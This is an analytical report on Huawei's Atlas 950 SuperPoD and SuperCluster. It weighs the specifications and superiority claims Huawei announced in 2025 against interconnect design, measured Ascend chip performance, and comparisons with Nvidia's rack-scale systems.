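# Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD and SuperCluster: the targets for late 2026 and what was delivered

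## What did Huawei promise for late 2026?

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, promised two artificial intelligence (AI) computing systems for the fourth quarter of 2026, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD and the Atlas 950 SuperCluster. Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, announced both in Shanghai on 18 September 2025, in his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. The SuperPoD is one machine with up to 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The SuperCluster joins 64 SuperPoDs and has more than 520,000 chips.

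He also said the SuperPoD would "far exceed its counterparts across all major metrics". The first counterpart he named was the NVL144, which Nvidia, the American market leader in AI chips, planned for the second half of 2026. He said the SuperCluster would be the most powerful computing cluster in the world.

### Chips, links and number formats

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. Training and running the model mostly involve multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, which an AI chip does in parallel on many small arithmetic units. The research group Epoch AI, in a 2026 study of Huawei's chips, describes the two main parts as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the die, stores the data and feeds it in. Huawei calls its chips neural processing units (NPUs), and they do the work that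 GPUs do in Nvidia's systems.

Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips, which have to exchange results as they work. *HybridEP* (2025), a paper on training across several data centres, lists the usual ways of dividing the job. In one of them, data parallelism, every chip has a full copy of the model and works through its own batch of examples. From that batch it calculates a gradient, which amounts to a small correction for each weight. The chips then have to combine their gradients before the next step, because otherwise the copies would become different models.

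A model that is too big for one chip's memory has to be split across several. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few of the model's layers, and each chip passes its results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across chips, which produces far more traffic between them. Many recent models also contain "experts", sub-networks of which only a few handle any given piece of text. If the experts are on different chips, each piece of text has to be sent to the right ones and the results sent back.

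Arithmetic units can sit idle while data is moving. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training with Ascend SuperPoDs, argues that efficiency in systems of 1,000 to 10,000 dies is determined by how communication is organized rather than by raw computing speed.

Engineers therefore build two kinds of connection. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) defines a scale-up system as one tightly coupled machine with high bandwidth and short, predictable delays, which may span many racks. Scale-out means joining relatively independent machines through a general network, which reaches further and contains faults better but carries less data per chip. In a current Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs, according to Epoch AI, each GPU can send 900 GB per second to the others in its rack and 100 GB per second to anything outside it. Programmers try to keep the heaviest traffic on the faster scale-up connections.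 *UB-Mesh* (2025) describes Huawei's own network design, which relies on the fact that most traffic in language model training is local.

Huawei's two product names follow the same division. Xu explained it to reporters in plain terms, as Sun (2025), in *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*, recorded. A SuperPoD, or "supernode" in translations from Chinese, is many racks that work as a single computer. A cluster is several supernodes on a network, with software to coordinate them, much like a cloud service. (In the keynote he was looser, and said that the SuperCluster's half a million chips would also work "as one machine".)

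The speeds in the announcement are given in arithmetic operations per second. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion (10^15) operations per second, and one EFLOPS is a million trillion (10^18). These speeds depend on the number format. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits, which allows at most 256 different values, and FP4 uses 4 bits, which allows at most 16. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take up less memory and need simpler circuits, so the new Ascend chip does twice as many operations per second in FP4 as in FP8. Comparing its FP4 speed with another chip's FP8 speed therefore makes it look twice as fast as it would if both were measured in FP8. All of Huawei's figures are theoretical peaks. In Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025), Anton Shilov cautioned that it remained to be seen whether the system could reach them in practice.

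### Why Huawei builds so large

Huawei cannot get the best chips made. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing that determines how many transistors fit on a given area of silicon. Xu said in the keynote that Huawei has no access to advanced nodes "for reasons we all know", and had therefore put its effort into connecting more chips. Gordon (2025) explained in *Huawei reveals plans for new Ascend AI chips and superclusters* that US sanctions keep Huawei from the most advanced production techniques of manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan. Xu repeated his point from the previous year that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time".

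According to Epoch AI, the best process that SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, has in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's 2026 chips.

Xu told reporters that a single Ascend chip is slightly slower than Nvidia's and uses a bit more power, but that Huawei could make up for this by using more chips. "You use five chips?" he said. "I can use ten." Epoch AI's figures show a larger gap than that. The Ascend 950 reaches 2 PFLOPS in FP4 and Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5, so on paper it would take nearly seven Ascend chips to match one B300. In FP8, the new Ascend chip is only about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

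Using more chips can make up for this only if the chips stay busy. In a second keynote on the same day, Yang Chaobin, who runs Huawei's division for network and computing equipment, said that as a conventional cluster grows, a smaller share of its computing power does useful work and training is interrupted more often, according to Huawei's published account (2025). He presented UnifiedBus, Huawei's protocol for linking the chips in a SuperPoD, as the solution, and said that with it useful computing power would grow in proportion to the number of chips. The whole plan depends on that claim, which cannot be confirmed by multiplying one chip's specifications by the number of chips.

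### The SuperPoD

The chip is the Ascend 950DT, which has the same die as the 950PR but different memory. A language model answers in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt (prefill), which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates its answer piece by piece (decode), which requires fetching the weights from memory repeatedly. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is meant for prefill and recommendation systems, while the 950DT is meant for decode and training. Xu promised that the 950DT would have 144 GB of Huawei's own HBM, readable at 4 TB per second, and 2 TB per second of bandwidth to other chips.

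In its full configuration the SuperPoD has 160 cabinets on 1,000 square metres of floor. Of these, 128 contain the chips, 64 to a cabinet, and 32 contain communications equipment. Nearly all of Xu's other figures come from multiplying the chip's specifications by 8,192:

| | One Ascend 950DT | Times 8,192 | Xu's figure for the SuperPoD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed in FP8 | 1 PFLOPS | 8.19 EFLOPS | 8 EFLOPS |
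| Speed in FP4 | 2 PFLOPS | 16.4 EFLOPS | 16 EFLOPS |
| Memory | 144 GB | 1,179,648 GB | 1,152 TB (at 1,024 GB to the TB) |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 16.4 PB/s | 16 PB/s, elsewhere 16.3 PB/s |

Epoch AI thinks the 2 TB per second of bandwidth per chip probably counts both directions, so that a chip can send 1 TB per second and receive another. In that case, the 16 PB per second total (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) counts every byte twice, once as it leaves a chip and once as it arrives at another, and the chips could send each other at most about 8 PB per second. The total also describes how much data the chips can send into the network, and how much reaches a distant chip depends on the connections in between.

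Xu said that the SuperPoD would process 4.91 million tokens (words or parts of words) per second in training and generate 19.6 million per second in use. He did not say which model these figures were for. A small model can run many times faster than a large one on the same hardware, so nobody outside Huawei can check either figure without knowing the model.

Huawei has since published more detail on the chip, which makes the promised totals look like a best case. Glenn K. Lockwood's *ascend 910*, a reference page that summarizes Huawei's white paper, lists the 950DT in three speed grades and with either 144 GB or 96 GB of memory. Only the top grade, at 1,034 TFLOPS (1.03 PFLOPS) in FP8, reaches the speed that Xu promised. In July 2026, Huawei's product page listed each SuperPoD cabinet with 64 chips, 96 GB of memory per chip, and 58.8 PFLOPS in FP8, or about 0.92 PFLOPS per chip. A full machine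 of these cabinets would have 7.5 EFLOPS, close to the promised speed, and 768 TB of memory, a third less than promised.

### The SuperCluster

The second product, the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, is 64 SuperPoDs on a common network. It has 524,288 chips in 10,240 cabinets, according to Tom's Hardware. Xu put its speed at 524 EFLOPS in FP8, which is again the chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of chips. In FP4, the speed is about 1,000 EFLOPS, or one ZFLOPS.

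Data travels between the SuperPoDs over Ethernet, the usual networking standard in data centres. Customers can choose between RoCE, an established protocol for moving data directly from one machine's memory to another's, and UBoE, which carries Huawei's UnifiedBus over Ethernet switches. Xu recommended UBoE because it has shorter delays and needs fewer switches and optical modules.

The cabinets alone would need about 64,000 square metres of floor space, which Tom's Hardware compares to nine soccer fields, and a real site would need more for cooling and power equipment. Huawei's product page lists a compute cabinet at roughly 100 kW, so the cluster's 8,192 compute cabinets would draw about 820 MW before any cooling outside the cabinets. That is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor, and few customers could house or power a cluster of this size.

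### What the wording commits Huawei to

Xu's sentences about size and date are more cautious than the headline numbers. He said that the SuperPoD would have "up to" 8,192 chips, and the number is a ceiling. According to Huawei's account of the second keynote, the machine grows in steps of 64 chips, which is one cabinet, so Huawei could sell a SuperPoD of a single cabinet and keep to the letter of the announcement. (The product page of July 2026 offered configurations of 64 or 1,024 chips.)

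The wording about timing is also loose. The SuperPoD would "be available" in the fourth quarter of 2026, and the SuperCluster would "go on the market" at the same time. A product is on the market once customers can order it, so neither phrase promises that Huawei would have delivered a full-size system by the end of the year, let alone that one would be running. The schedule also suggests that Huawei wasn't promising this, because Xu gave the Ascend 950DT chip the same release quarter as the two systems. To have a complete SuperCluster running by New Year, Huawei would have had to make, install and connect more than half a million of these new chips.

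The claims of superiority have no such hedges. Xu compared the SuperCluster with the American company xAI's Colossus, which he called the largest cluster at the time, and said the SuperCluster "will unequivocally be the world's most powerful computing cluster". Taken literally, that claim can be true only if a SuperCluster is built.

Huawei seems to have meant only that its planned machines were more powerful than those other companies had planned. In its press release of the same day, Huawei (2025) called the Atlas 950 SuperPoD and its planned 2027 successor "currently the most powerful SuperPoDs in the world", on the basis of other companies' published roadmaps. Neither machine was due to go on sale for more than a year, and in the keynote Xu gave the title of largest SuperPoD to the 384-chip model that Huawei was already shipping.

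Huawei could therefore meet a weak reading of each claim by publishing specifications and taking orders, but a strong reading requires working hardware.

| Claim | September 2025 wording | Weak reading | Strong reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | SuperPoD of up to 8,192 chips and 8 EFLOPS in FP8; SuperCluster of 64 SuperPoDs and 524 EFLOPS | The design allows these sizes | Customers have systems of these sizes |
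| Date | Both on sale in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Huawei takes orders by 31 December 2026 | Huawei has delivered both by then |
| Superiority over NVL144 | Ahead on "all major metrics" | Higher totals on paper, one machine against one machine | Faster at the same real work |
| Superiority over every other cluster | "the world's most powerful computing cluster" | Higher peak speed on paper than any other cluster | A running SuperCluster outperforms every other running cluster |

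## How does the design differ from CloudMatrix 384?

In CloudMatrix 384, the machine that Huawei launched in March 2025, every chip has a full-speed path to every other chip. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD gives that up in order to hold 21 times as many. (Huawei sells the older hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, and CloudMatrix 384 is strictly the cloud service that runs on it.)

### How CloudMatrix 384 connects its chips

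Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe CloudMatrix 384 in detail in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Most of them work for Huawei, and the rest work for the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow. The machine fills 16 racks. Twelve racks hold a total of 48 servers, each with eight Ascend 910C chips and four CPUs, and the other four racks hold only switches.

Each server contains seven switch chips, each with 16 links to a second layer of switch chips in the communications racks. Every second-layer chip has 48 ports, one per server. The network is non-blocking, meaning that data can leave a server as fast as its chips can exchange it internally, so traffic between servers never has to queue for a narrower link. According to Zuo and colleagues, communicating between servers instead of within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of latency.

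The number of switch ports also limits the size of the machine. Each server uses one port on a 48-port switch, so the machine can have at most 48 servers of eight chips, or 384 chips. Zuo and colleagues argue for larger machines partly because the network costs the same per chip at 192, 288 and 384 chips. This holds only until the second layer of switches is full, which happens at 384 chips.

The Ascend 910C has two identical dies in one package. Each die has 64 GB of memory, readable at 1.6 TB per second, according to *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for these machines. The chip supports BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, and INT8, an 8-bit integer format, but it has no FP8 hardware. Xu put the whole machine at up to 300 PFLOPS without naming a format. Liao's *Huawei’s Interconnect Bet* gives the same figure for BF16, which works out to 0.78 PFLOPS per chip.

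CloudMatrix 384 sends data between racks as light. Liao describes the connections inside the racks as optical too, while Epoch AI describes them as copper. Liao cites a count by Tom's Hardware of 6,912 optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light and back, or 18 for every Ascend chip. Liao also cites an outside estimate, based on data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the system draws about 559 kW, or nearly 1.5 kW per chip including switches. An Atlas 950 compute cabinet, at roughly 100 kW for 64 chips, comes to nearly 1.6 kW per chip before its share of the communications cabinets, so Huawei does not seem to have reduced the power per chip.

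### Measured speeds and deployment

Zuo and colleagues converted DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion weights, to INT8 and tested the machine on it. They used 256 of the 384 chips, 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. Those 160 chips have 320 dies, and each die held one expert, so nearly every token had to cross the network to reach its experts.

With prompts of 4,096 tokens, each chip processed 5,655 tokens per second. The 6,688 in the paper's abstract is a projection for an ideal case in which every expert gets an equal share of the work. In generation, each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second, and each user received a new token about every 49 milliseconds. When the researchers required a token within 15 milliseconds, the speed fell to 538 tokens per second because each chip could serve only 8 requests at once instead of 96. For both generation speeds, the researchers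 assumed that the model predicts one extra token at each step and that 70% of these predictions are accepted.

In published results, Nvidia's H100 running SGLang, an open-source serving program, processed 6,288 prompt tokens per second and generated 2,172 tokens per second. The Ascend chip was about 10% slower on both. Zuo and colleagues instead emphasize tokens per second per TFLOPS of peak speed, on which their system does better. This measure favors the Ascend chip in generation, which depends heavily on memory speed, because the 910C's memory is nearly as fast as the H100's but its arithmetic is slower.

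The researchers also timed the network by itself. Sending tokens to experts on 256 dies took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. But even though the network is non-blocking, the bandwidth per die fell by about a quarter, from 71 to 54 GB per second, as the group grew from 8 dies to 256. The researchers call this a scalability bottleneck in their current software.

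Xu said in September 2025 that Huawei had deployed more than 300 CloudMatrix 384 machines for over 20 customers, while Huawei's published account of the same event said "shipped". In March 2026 Zhang Xiwei, head of Huawei's computing product line, spoke of "hundreds" in commercial use, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026). By Huawei's count, the total was over 750 in July 2026 and over 1,000 in September.

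A thousand full machines would contain 384,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made roughly 610,000 Ascend 910Cs up to the end of 2025 and could make another 430,000 in 2026, which would be enough chips for Huawei's count to be right. The count doesn't show how many of the machines have all 384 chips.

### Longer links

An Atlas 950 SuperPoD's 160 cabinets are too far apart for the older cabling. Xu said that copper cables can connect at most two cabinets, and that existing optical links reach further but are less reliable.

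An unreliable link does more damage in a SuperPoD than in an ordinary network. UnifiedBus lets a chip read another chip's memory with the same kind of instruction it uses to read its own, and the processor may stall until the data arrives. According to Huawei's slides on *UB-Mesh* for the Hot Chips conference in August 2025, a flicker of more than 100 milliseconds in an optical link can make a chip fail. The slides give a rate of 3.9 flickers a day for a machine of 512 chips. At the same rate per chip, a machine of 8,192 chips would have about 62 a day.

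To deal with this, Huawei gives each optical module backup lanes and a second module that can take over if the first fails, and the hardware resends any lost data. Xu said that the system detects a fault and switches paths in on the order of 100 nanoseconds, a million times shorter than the dangerous flicker, without affecting the software. He claimed that this made the optical links 100 times more reliable and extended their range to over 200 metres. The slides also show a spare chip for each 64-chip cabinet, which takes over if another chip fails.

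Delay was the other difficulty. Xu put the best existing delay between chips in different cabinets at about 3 microseconds and Huawei's at 2.1. Light takes about one microsecond to travel through 200 metres of glass fibre, so on the longest links the fibre alone would account for almost half of the 2.1 microseconds. Xu didn't give the distance for that figure or say whether the delay stays that short when the network is busy. He was also describing designs, a year before the product was due.

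### Near and far chips

UnifiedBus gives programmers one way to address all of this hardware. Wei, in *Debriefing the Open Innovation Platform for UnifiedBus*, describes it as a single protocol for input/output, memory access and communication between processors, so data needs no translation in transit. CloudMatrix 384 uses version 1.0. Huawei published the version 2.0 specification, the basis of the Atlas 950, in September 2025 and revised it in May 2026, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification (Download Included)* (2026).

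Connections in the Atlas 950 differ greatly in speed, even though they share a protocol. *A story of unified bus* (2025) explains that a program uses the same memory commands over a short electrical link and a long fibre, but the links themselves can differ.

Connecting every pair of 8,192 chips directly would take about 33.5 million cables. Switches avoid that, but a non-blocking network of this size would have to carry 1 TB per second from each chip, 53 times the total traffic in CloudMatrix 384, where the network carries 0.4 TB per second from each of 384 chips. The two layers of switches in CloudMatrix 384 were already full, so Huawei would need switches with far more ports, or a third layer to carry the traffic again. The Atlas 950 has 32 communications cabinets, only eight times as many as the older machine. The *UB-Mesh* paper puts the network at 67% of the cost of a large system with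 a conventional design and 20% with Huawei's.

Huawei's design saves money by providing more bandwidth between nearby chips than between distant ones. The Hot Chips slides justify this with the example of training a model with about 2 trillion weights on texts of a million tokens. Tensor parallelism, which splits a layer across several chips, and sequence parallelism, which splits a long text across them, account for 99% of the data exchanged. The gradients combined in data parallelism account for only 0.4%. If the chips that share a layer or a text sit close together, the long links carry little data.

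Inside a cabinet, the 64 chips form a grid in which each chip has a direct link to every other chip in its row and column, so any chip can reach any other in at most two steps. An eight-by-eight grid of this kind takes 448 links, while linking every pair directly would take 2,016.

Accounts of the network beyond the cabinet differ. Epoch AI describes groups of 16 cabinets, or 1,024 chips, with another layer of switches connecting eight of these groups. In the Hot Chips slides, a single layer of optical switches connects all 128 cabinets without grouping them. The slides don't name the Atlas 950, but their example matches it in the number of chips and compute cabinets.

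The slides also show 128 switches labelled "100T". If that means 100 terabits per second each, which is how manufacturers usually rate switches, the optical layer can carry about 0.2 TB per second for each chip. A chip can send 1 TB per second, so if all of them sent data to other cabinets at once, each would get about a fifth of its full speed. That would be half of what a chip in CloudMatrix 384 gets to any part of its machine. Huawei has not published the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half, which would confirm or correct this rough estimate.

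The loss in training speed might still be small. In the *UB-Mesh* paper's simulations, training on Huawei's design came within 7% of the speed on a full-speed network. This depends on keeping traffic local, which is not always possible. The example in the slides divides each text among 128 chips, twice as many as a cabinet holds, so some of the heaviest traffic would have to leave the cabinet. Models with many experts may suffer less from low-bandwidth links. Epoch AI points out that their messages are very small, so the rate at which a chip can send and receive messages matters more than the bandwidth of any one link.

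### What each chip would gain or lose

Xu said the new machine would process 4.91 million tokens per second in training, 17 times as many as the older machine, and 19.6 million in inference (generating answers), 26.5 times as many. The new machine has 21.3 times as many chips, so each chip would train about 20% slower than before and generate answers about 24% faster.

| Per chip | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | New as a multiple of old |
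| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, from Xu's claims | 752 tokens/s | 599 tokens/s | 0.80 |
| Inference, from Xu's claims | 1,926 tokens/s | 2,393 tokens/s | 1.24 |
| Peak speed in BF16 | 0.78 PFLOPS | about 0.5 PFLOPS, if half the FP8 speed | 0.64 |
| Peak speed in 8 bits | about 1.5 PFLOPS (INT8) | 1 PFLOPS (FP8) | 0.67 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 1.25 |
| Bandwidth to other chips, one way | 0.4 TB/s | 1 TB/s | 2.5 |

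Weaker arithmetic could account for the whole drop in training speed. Xu gave no BF16 speed for the Ascend 950, but on many chips, the H100 among them, it is half the FP8 speed. That would make it about 0.5 PFLOPS, 36% below the 910C. The size of the chips points the same way. Epoch AI puts the 950 at two dies of about 400 square millimetres, against two of about 665 for the 910C, and thinks Huawei made them smaller because a small die is less likely to contain a defect. (The 910C's two dies are easy to overlook here. One of them alone reaches only 0.39 PFLOPS, which would make the new chip look faster than the old one.)

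If both machines train in BF16, a 20% drop is smaller than the chips' peak speeds suggest, and the Atlas 950 would have to get about a quarter more useful work out of each unit of peak speed than CloudMatrix 384 does. But the Atlas 950 may train in FP8, which CloudMatrix 384 cannot do. On paper, the Atlas 950's chips would then be 28% faster than the 910C in BF16. To end up 20% slower, they would have to deliver a nearly 40% smaller share of their peak speed than the 910C does, which would fit badly with Huawei's claim that useful computing power grows in proportion to the number of chips.

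Huawei has not said which format it used. Xu presented FP8 and the other short formats as a way to train more efficiently, which makes it somewhat more likely that Huawei used one of them, the less flattering possibility.

The inference claim is easier to trace. Xu's figures imply that an Ascend 910C generates 1,926 tokens per second, within 1% of the 1,943 that Zuo and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-R1. He may well have started from that test, or a very similar one, and assumed that all 384 chips were generating answers.

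In that case a gain of 24% is modest. Xu linked the gain to FP4, which halves the memory that weights take up in INT8. The new chip also reads its memory 25% faster, so the two changes together would let it read a model's weights up to 2.5 times as often. Other work, such as rereading the stored data for each conversation, may not shrink along with the weights, but the claimed gain is only about what the faster memory alone would give.

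## Would the Atlas 950 systems outperform Nvidia-based ones?

A full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would beat a single Nvidia rack at most large jobs, mainly because it has 160 cabinets, but it is far slower per cabinet and per chip. Even at full size, the SuperCluster would have about a quarter of the computing power of the largest AI data centre running in late 2026.

### Huawei's multiples over NVL144

In his keynote, Xu said the SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's NVL144, 6.7 times the computing power, 15 times the memory and 62 times the interconnect bandwidth.

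The first number compares Ascend packages with Nvidia dies. NVL144 has 144 GPU dies, two to a package, and 8,192 divided by 144 is about 56.9. But an Ascend 950 also has two dies, and Xu counted it as one processor. Comparing packages with packages gives 8,192 against 72, or 114 times as many. This makes Huawei's chips look weaker, because it implies that each Nvidia package is about 17 times as fast as an Ascend chip in FP8, rather than about 8 times as Xu's count suggests.

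The Atlas 950 SuperPoD's 6.7-fold compute advantage over Nvidia's NVL144 holds for FP8 but falls to 4.4-fold in FP4. Tom's Hardware lists the NVL144 at 1.2 EFLOPS in FP8 and 3.6 in FP4, against 8 and 16 for Huawei's system. The FP4 comparison may slightly understate the SuperPoD's advantage, because Nvidia's 3.6 EFLOPS works out to 50 PFLOPS per package, a rate that Nvidia quotes for inference. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, which implies only 35 PFLOPS per package. At that rate, the NVL144 would provide 2.5 EFLOPS in FP4, and the SuperPoD would provide a little over 6 times as much.

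Xu's claim that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 15 times the memory of NVL144 implies that NVL144 has about 77 TB, or more than 1 TB per package. That can't all be HBM. Nvidia announced Rubin with 288 GB of HBM per package, or 20.7 TB for the rack, and the rest is slower memory that belongs to the rack's CPUs. According to Epoch AI, early reports gave 1 TB of HBM to Rubin Ultra, the version after Rubin. Huawei's 1,152 TB is all HBM, so Xu's ratio understates the SuperPoD's advantage. Counting only HBM, the SuperPoD has 56 times as much as NVL144, or 37 times as much with the 96 GB chips on Huawei's product page.

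The bandwidth multiple is the most misleading of the four. The 62 comes from dividing Huawei's 16.3 PB per second by the Nvidia rack's 260 TB per second, and both totals count sending and receiving. But all 72 Nvidia packages can use their full bandwidth at once, whichever packages in the rack they are connecting to, while Huawei's network has less bandwidth between cabinets than within them. Between cabinets, the rough estimate of 0.2 TB per second per chip gives 1.6 PB per second in one direction for the whole machine, compared with 0.13 PB per second for Nvidia's rack. For traffic that leaves the cabinet, Huawei's advantage is therefore closer to 12 times.

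### 160 cabinets against one rack

All four multiples compare one Huawei product with one Nvidia product. That comparison is reasonable for a job that has to run on a single tightly connected machine, but a buyer with 1,000 square metres of floor space could fill it with Nvidia racks instead. Peddie pointed out in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super* that five NVL144 racks have 18 EFLOPS in FP4, more than Huawei's 160 cabinets.

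| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Nvidia rack | Ratio, whole machine | Ratio per cabinet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip packages | 8,192 | 72 | 114 | 0.71 |
| Speed in FP8 | 8 EFLOPS | 1.2 EFLOPS | 6.7 | 0.04 |
| Speed in FP4 | 16 EFLOPS | 3.6 EFLOPS | 4.4 | 0.03 |
| HBM | 1,152 TB | 20.7 TB | 56 | 0.35 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 16.3 PB/s | 0.26 PB/s | 62 | 0.39 |

Each Huawei cabinet has one twenty-fourth of the Nvidia rack's FP8 speed. Tom's Hardware counts a second Nvidia rack for cables and switches, which would make the fraction one twelfth. A Huawei cabinet has more than a third of the Nvidia rack's HBM and interconnect bandwidth, so Huawei's machine compares much better with Nvidia's at storing and moving data than at arithmetic.

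Huawei's machine probably also needs several times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same peak speed, though the available figures allow only a rough estimate. The compute cabinet on Huawei's product page draws about 1.7 MW per EFLOPS in FP8. At that efficiency, an Nvidia rack would draw about 2 MW, but liquid-cooled AI racks in 2026 draw a few hundred kilowatts at most.

Nvidia's rack is not the SuperPoD's only counterpart. Google connects up to 9,216 of its Ironwood chips in one system, as Epoch AI notes, and announced it in April 2025 at 42.5 EFLOPS in FP8. That is more chips than the Atlas 950 has and about five times the computing power, five months before Xu's keynote. (Google's network also gives nearby chips better connections than distant ones.)

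### What Nvidia shipped

Nvidia delivered its system in the second half of 2026, as planned, but under another name. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia announced it in 2025 as NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it NVL72 in 2026, counting packages, so the lower number does not mean the system was halved.

Nvidia calls the product Vera Rubin NVL72 in its November 2026 results announcement. It brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. According to Epoch AI, it has 72 GPUs in one rack, and each can send 1.8 TB per second to the others and read its own memory at 22 TB per second. The Ascend 950DT's rates are much lower, at 1 TB and 4 TB per second.

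The SuperPoD's chips have a combined memory bandwidth of about 33 PB per second, roughly 21 times the Nvidia rack's 1.6 PB per second. Generating text depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so the 6.7-fold advantage Xu cited in his speech may understate the SuperPoD's lead on that task.

### Measured speeds of the new chips

Peak figures assume that every chip meets the full specification and that its arithmetic units are never idle. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, October 2026) reports tests by SemiAnalysis that are relevant to both assumptions. The tests used one variant of the Ascend 950PR. The SuperPoD uses the 950DT, which has different memory, so the timings don't carry over directly.

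They found many variants of both chips, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Only some of the manufactured dies and memory stacks meet the target. Huawei also sells the weaker ones, pairing weaker memory with weaker dies. This probably also explains the speed grades in Huawei's white paper.

The chip Shan and Patel tested has 56 vector cores, which handle arithmetic other than large matrix multiplications. They ran a small program in which each memory read depends on the result of the previous one. A read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies running and 182 with 56 copies. With 64 copies it took 391 nanoseconds, probably because the last eight had to wait for a free core. Work that doesn't divide evenly among the cores can therefore take twice as long, and peak performance figures don't reflect this.

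The Chinese AI company DeepSeek provided better evidence on the 950DT itself when it published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes it as production code, so the chip was already serving real users. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives DeepSeek's figures from live traffic. Half of all requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens per second. Prompts averaged 98,440 tokens, but the system had already processed and stored 97% of that text.

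DeepSeek also published speed charts for the 950DT and for Nvidia's B200, a chip from the generation before Rubin. In *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a columnist for the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 read the values off the charts on 3 December 2026. Both tests spread the model's experts over 64 chips and used the same settings.

| Users served at once, per chip | Ascend 950DT, tokens/s per chip | B200, tokens/s per chip | Ascend as a share of B200 |
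| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With few users, the two chips are almost equally fast because neither has enough work to reach its limits. As users are added, each chip has to read more stored conversations from memory at every step. The B200 reads its memory twice as fast, so its lead grows. The 93% figure has little practical use because serving only eight users per chip is very expensive. The columnist infers from the live speed of 138 tokens per second that DeepSeek serves around 64 users per chip, though DeepSeek has not confirmed that user count. At that load, the Ascend chip has 47% of the B200's speed.

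In processing prompts, the Ascend chip was about 37% as fast as the B200. The columnist lists it at 804 TFLOPS in FP8, against 4,500 for the B200, so on paper it should have managed only 18%. But this doesn't mean that the Ascend chip exceeded its specifications. DeepSeek's settings aim for quick responses, and they leave much of the B200's arithmetic idle. (At 804 TFLOPS per chip, a SuperPoD would have 6.6 EFLOPS, and Xu's multiple of 6.7 would shrink to 5.5.)

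If each Ascend chip performs at 36% of a B200, as these results suggest, the SuperPoD's 8,192 chips would generate roughly as much text as 41 racks of 72 B200s. Rubin reads its memory 2.75 times as fast as a B200, so if generation speeds up in proportion, the SuperPoD would match about 15 Vera Rubin racks. Huawei's claim to beat one Nvidia rack would then hold easily, but the SuperPoD would need more than ten cabinets for each rack it matched. Since DeepSeek needed only 64 chips per group, 128 separate Huawei cabinets could presumably do the same work without being joined into a SuperPoD.

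MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, made the bolder claim that its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the 950DT, as many as rival models do on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, 7 December 2026). This compares different models as well as different chips, and a model that needs less computation per token will run faster on any hardware. Speed also depends heavily on software. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements in which the same GB300 rack generated 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

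These results are all for inference. Epoch AI says DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on earlier Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia because it couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's software for programming the chips, years behind Nvidia's equivalent, while Shan and Patel call Huawei's software and tools "already mature and well developed". DeepSeek's inference results support Shan and Patel's view, at least for a company that can write its own low-level code, but they don't show whether the software is good enough for training.

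### When the larger machine is worth having

The best technical argument for a SuperPoD is that some models need more memory and more chips than one Nvidia rack has. Xu mentioned future models of over 10 trillion weights. One Nvidia rack could run such a model, because in FP4 the weights take up about 5 TB, a quarter of the rack's HBM. Training it takes more memory, because common methods keep about 16 bytes for every weight, including the gradient and running averages of past gradients. For 10 trillion weights, that is about 160 TB, which would take up only a seventh of a SuperPoD's memory but would fill eight Nvidia racks, and those racks would have to exchange data over the slower network between them.

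Models with many experts could also benefit. With more chips in the group, each chip holds fewer experts and has more memory left for users' conversations.

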